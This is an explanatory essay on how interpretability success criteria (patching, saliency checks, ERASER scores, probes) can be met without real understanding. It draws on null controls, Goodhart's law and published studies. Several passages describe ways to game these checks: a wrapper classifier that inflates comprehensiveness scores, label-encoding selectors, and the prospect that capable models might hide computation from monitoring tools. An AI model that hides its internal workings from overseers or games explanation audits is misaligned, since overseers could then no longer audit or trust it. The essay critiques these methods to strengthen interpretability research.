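# Interpretability claims that pass their tests without delivering understanding

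## Success criteria in interpretability and how they can be met without understanding

Interpretability is AI research that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training data, but training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine the network's behaviour, and nobody writes down what each one does. Researchers therefore propose explanations after training, for instance that one component copies names from earlier in a sentence. They accept an explanation as a finding if it scores high enough on a measurable test.

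High scores have been easier to achieve than explanations of how a network works. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, collects cases in which well-known methods returned plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Those networks had learned nothing, so they had no learned mechanism to explain.

### Inside a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model receives text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. At each token's position it holds a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, a layer only ever adds to this vector. Leaving out some rescaling steps:

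vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

The running sum is called the residual stream. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions. Each head computes how much weight to give the other positions, then adds a weighted mixture of information from them to the stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix, and it often helps recall facts. An activation is the vector that the network computes at any of these points for a given input. After the last layer, the network converts the stream into one number per candidate token, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

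Many experiments use one task, indirect object identification. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied it in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store ...", the model should continue with "Mary".

GPT-2 small's measured performance on this task depends on the metric. Over 100,000 examples, Wang and colleagues found that the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Yet the right name's probability averaged only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model's next token matched the expected name on 79.7% of the paper's own set of prompts.

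### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what breaks. The crudest version sets the component's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the usual one. Wang and colleagues got noisy results that way, so they replaced the output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. This kept the grammar but removed the information about which name occurs twice.

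Activation patching targets the components that respond to a specific difference between two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one activation with the saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark. The researcher repeats the test for every component of interest. Patching a component that handles English grammar will not change the output, because both prompts are in English.

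Copying activations from a working run into a corrupted one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a working run tests whether they are necessary. Suppose that either of two heads can do a job alone. Corrupting either one changes nothing because the other still works, so a researcher who tests only necessity will conclude that neither head matters. If the job needs both heads, restoring just one has no effect, so a researcher who tests only sufficiency will miss both.

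Real networks can compensate for ablated components. When Wang and colleagues ablated the heads that normally copy the right name, backup heads took over that function. In a separate study cited by Heimersheim and Nanda, this kind of compensation made up for about 70% of the lost effect. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, in an idealised model, each patch on its own can flip a decision even though no single ablation does. Results also depend on the set-up. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Zhang and Nanda varied the metric and the way of corrupting the prompt, and in several settings they got quite different pictures of which components matter. The claim that a head matters for a task is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the intervention, the prompts and the metric.

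### Claim, criterion and gap

An interpretability claim describes how a network works. For the example sentence, the claim might be that GPT-2 small finds the name that occurs twice, suppresses it and outputs the other one. A success criterion requires a high score on some measure. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) gives a criterion for circuits, the subsets of components that supposedly carry out a behaviour. When the computation is routed through the circuit, the model must do the task as it did before, within a small tolerance fixed in advance.

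A circuit can pass that test even if the claim about it is false or badly incomplete. The circuit may leave out backup heads that matter on other prompts, and a different subset of components may pass just as well. Methods that learn a simplified copy of part of a network have the same problem. Barez and colleagues point out that such a copy can reproduce the activations accurately while using a different algorithm from the network's own. A technically compliant solution is a result that meets the stated criterion without explaining how the network works.

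*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates two easily confused causes. Sometimes the researcher has measured the wrong quantity. For example, a paper may report that a network uses a concept when the evidence shows only that a classifier can read the concept off the activations. Other times the quantity is right, but several incompatible explanations fit it equally well, which statisticians call non-identifiability. More data will not fix either problem. A researcher has to change the measurement, test the network with more discriminating queries, or narrow the range of explanations allowed.

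The criteria are meant to measure what is usually called faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, use a thought experiment to show that faithfulness can change while plausibility stays the same. They start with a faithful and convincing explanation of one system, then replace that system with one that decides differently, without changing the explanation. The explanation is still as convincing to people as before, but it is no longer faithful.

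Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human judgement from the measurement of faithfulness because a person able to judge it would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also reject user performance as a measure, and show why with an invented system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking highlights, catch more of the errors and do better at their task, although the highlights are unrelated to how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg also think perfect faithfulness is unattainable, since any explanation simplifies, and want faithfulness measured by degree.

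The literature proposes three testable uses for understanding a network. The first is predicting what the network does on new inputs. Barez and colleagues measure this by how much more often people predict the behaviour correctly with the explanation than without it. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark, counts only the improvement over methods that never look inside the model, because prompting alone sometimes reveals the answer. The second use is predicting what an ablation or a patch will do. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) holds that a claim is falsifiable only if it makes such effects predictable, and finds that many current interpretations fall short. The third use is helping someone find or fix a fault.

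The invented highlighter shows why one of these uses is not enough. It would do well in a fault-finding test because highlighted punctuation reliably indicates a wrong answer. But it also implies that the highlighted words drove the decision, and deleting those words and rerunning the model would show that they had no special effect.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about British monetary policy, that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which selecting or acting on a proxy breaks its relation to the goal. Each has an interpretability case:

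- Regressional: selection for an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors. A researcher keeps the best-scoring of many candidate circuits, and with it the one that the test prompts happened to favour.
- Extremal: very high values of the proxy lie where the old relation no longer holds. A circuit reaches a nearly perfect score by growing until it contains most of the network.
- Causal: someone raises the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal. A team changes its method of ablation, and the same circuit, no better understood than before, gets a higher score.
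- Adversarial: another agent with its own aims exploits the proxy. A model learns to store information where its developers' monitoring tools do not pick it up.

The regressional form is the mildest, and Manheim and Garrabrant regard it as unavoidable. They model it as a proxy equal to the goal plus normally distributed noise. Suppose an explanation's score is its true quality plus an independent error, both standard normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The variances add up to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. A researcher tries 100 explanations and publishes the one with the highest score. The largest of 100 standard normal draws is about 2.5 on average, so the winning score is about 2.5 × 1.41, or 3.5. Since quality and error vary equally, on average half of any score is quality and half is error. The published explanation therefore has an average quality of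 about 1.8. The best of the 100 explanations has an average quality of about 2.5, so choosing by score loses about 0.7 in quality on average.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of rational agents, calls this the easiest form of the problem to fix, because Bayes' rule corrects for it. Here that means halving the score. But the correction requires knowing how large the errors are compared with the real differences in quality, which nobody knows for most interpretability scores. The practical substitute is to test the winner again on fresh prompts. This works if the error came from the choice of prompts, and the score then falls to about 1.8. But if the error is in the criterion itself, the second test repeats it and the score stays at 3.5.

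The example is also mild, because a higher score still means higher quality on average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that this depends on how common very large errors are. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further selection is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. As *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises the pattern, selection keeps helping when extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors, and gets worse as extreme errors become relatively more common. Nobody has measured how common these extremes are for interpretability scores in general. But a method flexible enough to fit almost anything can produce very large errors, so there is reason to expect problems with the more flexible methods.

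### Where the pressure comes from

The most familiar source is selection by researchers, who choose the prompts, the metric, the behaviour and the examples that go into the paper. Barez and colleagues criticise carefully picked examples and missing baselines across the field. Whole communities also select, for example through public leaderboards. Schuff and colleagues studied ten systems from a leaderboard for question answering, on which systems also point to the sentences that support their answers. Its scores agreed poorly with crowdworkers' ratings and became less informative with continued use. The study documents Goodhart's law for explanation scores, but it does not show a loss of faithfulness, because the ratings measure how good an explanation appears to people.

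Many interpretability methods learn the explanation itself by adjusting thousands or millions of parameters to maximise a score. This optimises the score far harder than a person could, so an explanation can score well without providing understanding even if no one cheats. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examines short written descriptions of a network's internal features and reports a collision rate of 82.1%, where a collision is a description that fits several different features. Such descriptions are commonly scored by how accurately a judge model can use them to predict when the feature is active, and this score does not penalise collisions. Experts wrote the descriptions counted in the paper, which predicts that automatic systems that maximise this score will do at least as badly.

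The network being explained can also be optimised to pass an interpretability test. Jacovi and Goldberg cite work from 2019 that deliberately trained models to imitate another model's predictions while yielding different explanations. Barez and colleagues raise the possibility that, once interpretability tools are in regular use, capable models might do something similar without being deliberately trained to, by spreading a computation over many components or hiding information in entangled representations. Fresh prompts and honest reporting address much of the problem when the explanation is what gets optimised, but do little against a network that has learned to pass the test.

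### Null controls

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon into an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran an analysis that was standard at the time. The analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted emotion. It had tested many small volumes of the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

A null control applies the same idea deliberately, by running the whole method where there is nothing to find and recording the score it reaches. In the best-of-100 example, the control would be 100 explanations of zero quality. The best of them would still score about 2.5, which makes a score of 3.5 less impressive.

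*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a small demonstration with BERT, an older language model, after all its weights were randomised. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations for 300 sentences from film reviews told positive reviews from negative ones better than chance. This kind of result need not be luck, because different words produce different activations even in a random network, and a classifier can learn from the words. Correcting for chance would not remove this effect, but comparing a trained model's results with those of a random network exposes it.

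Which null to use depends on the claim. Random weights show whether training made any difference, and shuffled labels show how much the method can fit without a real pattern. Reinitialising a single block, or using a half-trained version of the network, gives a narrower comparison. The extra work is often small. Twenty null runs are enough for a test at the usual 5% level, because a real result that beats all of them has a p-value of 1/21.

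Researchers have repeatedly had to introduce random controls, using randomised weights for heat maps in 2018, random labels for classifiers in 2019, and random baselines for later methods. A score such as 90% accuracy doesn't show how well a method would score if there were nothing to find. Methods also differ in how flexibly they can fit data, so a baseline measured for an older method doesn't show how well a new one would score through flexibility alone. Beating a random baseline rules out the hypothesis that there was nothing to find, but it doesn't establish which of several rival explanations is correct. Researchers have found many incompatible circuits for one behaviour, even after selecting for high faithfulness and small size.

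## Explanations that highlight input words, from 2018

A saliency method scores each part of a network's input, such as a pixel or a word, by how much it mattered to the output. Researchers usually display the scores as a heat map over the input. Many methods start from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one part of the input changes slightly. Gradient×input multiplies that rate by the input's own value, and integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values while computing the gradient. GradCAM, a method for image networks, takes the gradient at a late layer instead of at the pixels. For text, some researchers use a transformer's attention weights as the scores. Others use LIME, which repeatedly deletes random words and fits a linear model to the resulting changes in output.

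Researchers often judged these maps by whether they looked sensible. If the network classified an image as a bird and the map outlined the bird, the map passed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that a picture can pass this test without depending on a network at all. An edge detector, a classical image filter that uses no network or training data, produces pictures strikingly similar to some methods' maps.

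### Randomising the network

In one of two null controls, Adebayo and colleagues took an image classifier trained on photographs and replaced its weights with random numbers, block by block from the output end, recomputing the maps after each step. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change. The plain gradient and GradCAM maps changed, but the maps from Guided Backpropagation, and from its combination with GradCAM, stayed the same however much of the network was random.

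For the other control, the researchers trained small networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training images. Such a network has learned nothing general about what a zero looks like, yet the Guided Backpropagation map for a handwritten zero still marked most of the digit as positive evidence.

With integrated gradients and gradient×input, the outline of the bird remained visible after many blocks had been randomized. A rank correlation that ignored plus and minus signs also stayed high, but with the signs included, it dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. This happened because both methods multiply by the input, and an image multiplied by random numbers still looks like the image, especially when the background is zero. A researcher who looked only at the picture, or chose the correlation without signs, could have mistaken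 maps of a random network for real explanations.

A map that fails this test doesn't depend on the weights, so it can't help anyone find a fault in them. Passing means much less, because even a program that used the weights to generate random noise would pass easily. Its maps would change completely with every new set of weights.

Researchers soon treated the test as something to pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient×input so that its maps respond far more to randomisation. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the tested methods that leave the gradient computation unmodified are sensitive to randomised weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still uses the check. It reports that its maps change a lot after randomisation and takes this as a sign that the highlighted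 regions are what the model sees. The noise program shows why that conclusion is too strong.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, deleting words offered a more direct test. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets, proposed two scores that became standard. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted label on the full text x, and let r be the highlighted words. Then:

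comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the words the model relied on should lower its confidence, and sufficiency should be low, because those words alone should be enough to preserve it. Suppose a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 for a short film review. If the probability is 0.4 without the highlighted words and 0.65 with only those words, comprehensiveness is 0.3 and sufficiency is 0.05. When a method ranks all the words, the benchmark repeats the calculation for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% and averages the results.

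In principle, researchers could use the scores to distinguish faithful highlights from merely plausible ones. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues found that attention weights matched the passages people had marked as evidence better than LIME did, but LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, 0.19 against 0.13. Random highlights, which served as a null control, scored 0.06. They called the measurement of faithfulness an open question and offered the two scores as a starting point.

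### Masked inputs unlike any real input

Both formulas require running the model on text with words missing, but a classifier trained on whole reviews had no such text in its training data. A common worry is that its confidence might fall because the input is unusual, not because the evidence is gone. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) find this argument incomplete, because for one particular trained model, removing the words clearly caused the fall in confidence.

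Their own objection is that the model's output on such inputs depends on things that nobody expects an explanation to reflect. They give the example of BERT trained to label single words as positive or negative. Hiding the only word leaves a mask token, which never occurred in that training data. The model's output for that token therefore comes largely from the random starting weights and the training settings, and every word's importance score includes this arbitrary number.

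Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, turned this weakness into an exploit. They built a wrapper around an ordinary classifier and saliency method. It works as follows:

1. For every training text, the researchers make three versions: the whole text, the highlighted words alone (the top 10%), and the text without the highlighted words.
2. They train a second model, the case detector, to tell the versions apart. For the two masked versions it must also name the label that the classifier predicted. With two labels, this makes five cases.
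3. When the detector reports a whole text, the wrapper passes it to the original classifier and returns that classifier's answer.
4. When it reports highlighted words alone, the wrapper returns a probability of 1 for the detected label.
5. When it reports a text without its highlighted words, the wrapper returns 0 for the detected label and 1 for a different one.

If the detector never errs and the classifier's confidence on the whole text is c, comprehensiveness equals c and sufficiency equals c − 1, the best possible values for that c. The table gives the comprehensiveness that Hsia and colleagues measured on Movies, the benchmark's film reviews.

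| Highlights | Without the wrapper | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The classifier's F1 score, a measure of how well it labels the reviews, was 92.4 in all eight cases. Random highlights with the wrapper scored better than every real method without it, even though they were chosen without using the classifier. An imperfect detector was enough, with accuracy ranging from 85% to 94% on Movies.

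Sufficiency improved by only 0.05 on average because the classifier was already 85.8% confident when it received only the highlighted words. It was also 77.7% confident without them, which left plenty of room to raise comprehensiveness. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, LIME with the wrapper reached the theoretical maximum for the two scores combined.

On whole reviews, the wrapped model uses the same classifier as before and the highlights are the same, so they are exactly as faithful as they were. A fivefold rise in the score for attention can only come from the model's behaviour on inputs it would never receive in normal use. Ordinary developers have no reason to build such a wrapper, but one who has to pass an audit based on these scores might.

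### Label encoding and EVAL-X

Some classifiers seem to avoid the problem by design. A selector network picks a few words from the text, and a predictor network classifies the text from those words alone. DeYoung and colleagues regarded such models as inherently faithful, since it is clear which words the predictor used.

The selector, however, reads the whole text. If the two networks train together, the selector can work out the label and encode it in its choice of words. It might pick a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. The predictor then recovers the selector's label every time, but the user can't learn from the highlighted punctuation why a review was classified as positive.

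*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proved that joint training favours such codes. The optimal selector picks at most one feature when the input fully determines the label, there are no more labels than input features, and training penalises each extra feature selected. In an experiment with a method called L2X, the selector chose a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and the predictor named the digit correctly from that pixel 96.0% of the time.

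Joint training can also produce explanations that omit an input used to decide which others matter. Jethani and colleagues describe patients with chest pain, for whom a blood test might show whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative. A selector can use the blood test to choose the image, pass on only that image and never highlight the test, even though the test mattered for every patient.

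To detect label encoding they proposed EVAL-X, which replaces the predictor with an independently trained evaluator. During training, a random mask hides each feature with probability one half, and the evaluator learns to predict the true label from the rest. In symbols, training maximises the average of

log q(y | x with a random half of its features hidden)

where q is the probability that the evaluator gives to the true label y. (The half is an average, since each feature has its own coin toss.) Random masks contain no information about the label, so the evaluator has no code to learn. The researcher then gives it the selector's choices and measures its accuracy. With L2X's single pixels, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, about what guessing among ten digits would achieve. Jethani and colleagues also built a selector of their own, REAL-X, whose predictor learns from random masks. Its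 accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%.

Hsia and colleagues then found two encodings that EVAL-X did not catch. They counted a method as caught if accuracy dropped by more than 10%. The simpler encoding compares how often each word in the training data appears under one label and under the others. In a new review, it highlights the words most typical of the label the classifier predicted. With 10 highlighted words, the evaluator's accuracy was 83.7%, against 92.5% for the classifier. With 100 words, the two were practically equal. EVAL-X did catch the five-word version, where accuracy was 77.6%.

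The other encoding uses the evaluator itself to find and highlight any single word that makes it output the classifier's label, so the evaluator's accuracy matches the classifier's exactly. Someone without access to the evaluator can train substitutes, because the data and the procedure are known. With four substitutes voting on the words, the encoding passed the accuracy test with 50 or more words.

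In both cases the highlights depend on the classifier only through its final answer, so they cannot show how it reached that answer. The word-count encoding is still more informative than the punctuation code, because words that are much more common in positive reviews are evidence that a review is positive. An evaluator that has no information about the classifier cannot reject them on reasonable grounds. EVAL-X tests whether the highlights support the label, not whether the classifier used them, and Hase and colleagues had already objected that a separate evaluation model might not reflect faithfulness to the model that does the task. The encoding that uses the evaluator is a more serious problem for EVAL-X, because it passes with one word, and the metric was supposed to expose single-feature codes.

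### Searching for the best-scoring highlights

Optimising these scores may still be legitimate. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) ask why, if a metric represents the quality of an explanation, anyone designs a method by intuition and scores it afterwards instead of searching directly for the best-scoring explanation.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend only on how a method ranks the words. A 19-word sentence, the average length in Zhou and Shah's data, has about 120 quadrillion possible rankings, too many to try. They therefore used beam search, which tries each word in first place, keeps the 100 best partial rankings, tries every remaining word in second place, and so on. On a sentiment classifier, the search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740 and a sufficiency of 0.020. LIME, the best existing method, reached 0.682 and 0.033 and took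 slightly longer.

The obvious danger is Goodhart's law, so they also scored the results on four metrics that the search had not optimised:

- Removing words in the order of the ranking changed the classifier's decision after 25.2% of the words on average, the best result of any method. LIME needed 28.1%.
- Removing only the top word changed 25.0% of decisions, close to the best method's 26.4%.
- On agreement between the ranking and the effect of deleting each word separately, the search came third. The winner defines importance as that very effect, so it scores perfectly by construction.
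- On the remaining metric, which checks whether confidence rises steadily as words return, random highlights beat every real method. Zhou and Shah attribute this to a flaw in the metric.

They also tested the search on data where they knew the right answer. They gave sentences random labels and inserted words such as "terrible" or "excellent" to match the labels, so that a classifier could do well only by using the insertions. The search found these words every time, as LIME did. The search did less well when the clues were small substitutions, such as "a" for one label and "the" for the other. No explainer can optimise directly for a test of this kind, because it doesn't have access to the right answer.

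These findings are compatible with the wrapper, because Zhou and Shah kept the classifier fixed and optimised the highlights, while Hsia and colleagues kept the highlights fixed and changed the classifier. An ordinary classifier seems to leave limited room for worthless word rankings to score well, but someone who controls the classifier has far more room. Hsia and colleagues think the whole purpose of a benchmark is to invite optimisation, and that a good one produces real progress when people try to beat it.

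The case for searching is still narrow and rests mainly on one classifier and short sentences. Hase and colleagues also got a less reassuring result on longer texts. They allowed each method up to about 1,000 runs of the model per explanation. Guessing sets of words and keeping the best-scoring set beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons. Anyone who makes enough guesses can therefore get a good sufficiency score without knowing how the model works.

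Years of competition may also do more damage than one search. On the question-answering leaderboard that Schuff and colleagues studied, the correlation between the official score and people's ratings of the explanations declined over successive 12-month windows, from moderately positive to negative for some ratings. Zhou and Shah want explanations to be tested outside the metrics, by whether they make a measurable difference to a practical job, such as finding a misleading pattern that a model has learned.

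### Training on masked inputs

One repair is to train the model on masked text as well. Hase and colleagues added a copy of every training text with the same label but with 50% to 95% of its words hidden at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets, but raised accuracy on masked text by up to 22.9 points.

The explanation scores often got much worse. On BoolQ, the comprehensiveness of the best highlights found by random guessing fell from 0.56 to 0.32. The drop suggests that much of the standard models' higher score came from their reactions to unfamiliar input, even though nobody had tampered with them. Hase and colleagues argue that appearing easier to explain is not a good reason to prefer the standard models.

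The repair has to happen during training, so it doesn't help with a model already in use. It reduces the influence of the random starting weights but isn't guaranteed to remove it. It also offers little protection against a deliberate wrapper, because a case detector can still recognise masked text after the classifier has been trained on it.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a test called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. The researcher deletes the pixels that a method ranks as most important from all training and test images, trains a new network on the altered training images, and measures its accuracy. A large drop in accuracy counts in the method's favour. The drop can't be due to the network being unfamiliar with images that have missing pixels, because it was trained on images with the same kind of gaps.

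The test takes a lot of compute because it requires five training runs for each method and each level of deletion. It can also miss important features that have duplicates, because accuracy may not fall until every copy is deleted. It doesn't prevent label encoding either, and Jethani and colleagues point out that the new network can learn the code from the pattern of deletions. Hsia and colleagues make the more basic objection that the retrained network is no longer the one the explanations were meant for.

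*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; latest version at a 2026 workshop) shows how much that matters. In a variant of its example, each image has two pixels. The first always equals the label and the second is random. Suppose a badly trained network relies on the second pixel. An accurate map highlights that pixel and the test deletes it, but a new network trained on the altered images still predicts the label perfectly from the first pixel, so the accurate map gets the worst possible score. A map that always highlights the first pixel, whatever the network does, gets the best possible score. Remove-and-retrain identifies the pixels that contain information about the label, which may not be the pixels the original network uses.

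The problem also shows up on real images. Song and colleagues blurred saliency maps without using the network or the image. Such blurring can't add information about the network and can destroy some, yet it improved the remove-and-retrain score in 76 of 81 comparisons. A later version of the test was designed to correct for information in the shape of the deletions, but blurring still improved the score in 78 of 81.

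The likely reason is that blurred maps lead the test to delete solid patches, which removes more of an object than deleting scattered pixels does. On photographs of birds, deleting a random half of the pixels left the retrained network 71% accurate. Deleting one random rectangle of the same area left it 28% accurate, although neither choice used any information about the network. Song and colleagues want researchers to keep using the test but report how blurry each map is alongside its score. Their experiments used only images, and they expect the bias may take a different form in text.

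## Probes that learn the task themselves, from 2019

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from a network's activations. To probe a language model for parts of speech, a researcher runs it on sentences in which people have tagged every word as a noun, a verb and so on, and saves the activation at each word. Without changing the model's weights, the researcher trains the probe to predict each word's tag from that activation alone, then tests the probe on new sentences. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activation's numbers for each tag and picks the tag with the highest sum. An MLP probe has one or more hidden layers, so it can combine the numbers in more complicated ways.

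A probe trained to predict part-of-speech tags from a language model's activations can score well even if the model doesn't represent parts of speech. If the probe is flexible enough, it can learn the tagging task itself from activations that do little more than identify the word. Researchers had read high probe accuracy as evidence that the model had learned to represent parts of speech, because the model was not trained to tag them.

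### Fitting labels from memory

Suppose that each activation has 768 numbers, as in the standard version of BERT, and that there are 700 training examples with yes/no labels. Write xᵢ for the activation of example i and yᵢ for its label, +1 or −1. A linear probe with weights w fits every example if

w · xᵢ = yᵢ for i = 1, …, 700

These are 700 linear equations in 768 unknowns. If none of the activations is a weighted sum of the others, the equations have a solution for every possible labelling, including a random one. Perfect accuracy on the training examples is therefore guaranteed and is no evidence about the network. Alignment maps, the learned functions that match activations to the variables of an algorithm, have the same capacity problem in a more severe form.

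Testing on new examples reveals when a probe has fitted coin tosses, because its accuracy falls to about 50%. This test is less effective for language, because many of the same words appear in both the training and test sentences. "The", for example, is a determiner in both. A probe can identify the word from its activation and output the tag it learned for that word. Its held-out accuracy will then be high even if the activations contain nothing about parts of speech beyond the word's identity.

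### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a null control for this kind of memorising. The control assigns each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, and the word keeps that tag wherever it occurs, so "run" might be tagged as a determiner in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. The best possible score is the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus lucky guesses on the rest.

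They defined selectivity as the gap between the real task and this control task:

selectivity = accuracy on the real tags − accuracy on the random tags

The table gives their results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018 that uses recurrent layers instead of a transformer.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
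| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger MLP gained 0.1 points on the real tags but could memorise far more random ones. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a similar MLP did better on the control (93.0%) than on the real task (92.3%). Dropout, which is commonly used to reduce overfitting by switching off random units during training, did not reliably help. A probe with low selectivity hasn't necessarily memorised the real tags, but its high accuracy can't rule this out.

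Selectivity also distinguished ELMo from a partly random network more clearly than accuracy did. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors but replaced the recurrent layers above them with untrained ones. A linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on this network and 96.6% on the second layer of the real ELMo, so by accuracy alone, training those layers seemed to make almost no difference. Selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the probe on the trained layer could rely less on the word's identity and had to use something ELMo had computed from context.

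### The case for the best probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the preference for weak probes. In their view, probing means estimating the mutual information between the activations R and the property T, which is the number of bits by which knowing R reduces uncertainty about T. A probe gives a lower bound on it:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − (the probe's average log loss, in bits)

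where H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before anyone looks at the activation. A more accurate probe has a lower loss and brings the bound closer to the true value, so researchers should use the best probe they can train. On this account, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes the property.

They then concluded from their own definition that BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does. BERT computes its activations from the sentence, and no computation can add information about its input. In principle, BERT loses no information either, because two different sentences practically never produce identical activations. The answer to the probing question is therefore known before the experiment. By the same measure, a text encrypted with a fixed key contains as much information about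 grammar as the original.

The gain over a simpler baseline can vary. Pimentel and colleagues used fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context, as the baseline. For English, uncertainty about the tag fell from 3.61 bits to 0.39 bits given the fastText vector and to 0.23 bits given BERT's activation, so BERT's gain over fastText was 0.16 bits. BERT beat fastText on this task in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical dependencies, BERT's largest gain was 12% of the initial uncertainty, again in English.

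They also objected to control tasks. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table with no trained parameters. It returns the tag a word had in training, or the most common tag if the word is new. If 5% of test words are new and the most common tag is wrong for 85% of them, the table scores 1 − 0.05 × 0.85, or about 96%. High selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is a normal part of knowing a language.

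The mathematical argument is sound, but it means that mutual information is a poor measure of what a network has done. Information in an activation is useless to later layers that can't extract it, just as an encrypted text is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. In Pimentel and colleagues' own estimates, BERT appeared to contain less information than fastText in several languages, which their theory forbids. They attributed this to real probes, trained on limited data, failing to extract everything that is there, and called for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction. *Before the Choice* (2026), which proposes standards for studying how language models represent future events, accepts that activations hold no information that isn't already in the input. Its definition of such a representation therefore includes a comparison with what can be reconstructed from the input.

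### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offered a way to measure ease of extraction. Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the activations, while only the sender has the tags. The description length is the number of bits needed to transmit the tags, including the cost of the probe that helps to compress them. In the version that is easiest to run, called the online code, the calculation goes as follows:

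1. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the tags without a probe, at log₂ 45 ≈ 5.5 bits each.
2. Both sides train the same probe on those tags.
3. The sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. A tag to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so confident correct predictions are cheap and confident mistakes are expensive.
4. Both sides retrain on everything sent so far and continue with larger blocks until the data run out.

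A probe that needs many examples before it predicts well makes the early blocks expensive. Accuracy at the end of training hides that cost.

With ELMo's word vectors, before any context enters, the real tags took 173 kilobits to transmit and the random ones took 302, compared with about 5,100 for either set without a probe. Accuracy alone would suggest that the vectors encode random tags better than parts of speech, since an MLP probe with two hidden layers reached 96.3% on the random tags and 93.7% on the real ones. Another version of the method directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and removes hidden units that take more bits than they save. It kept 33 and 49 units in the two hidden layers for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the random ones.

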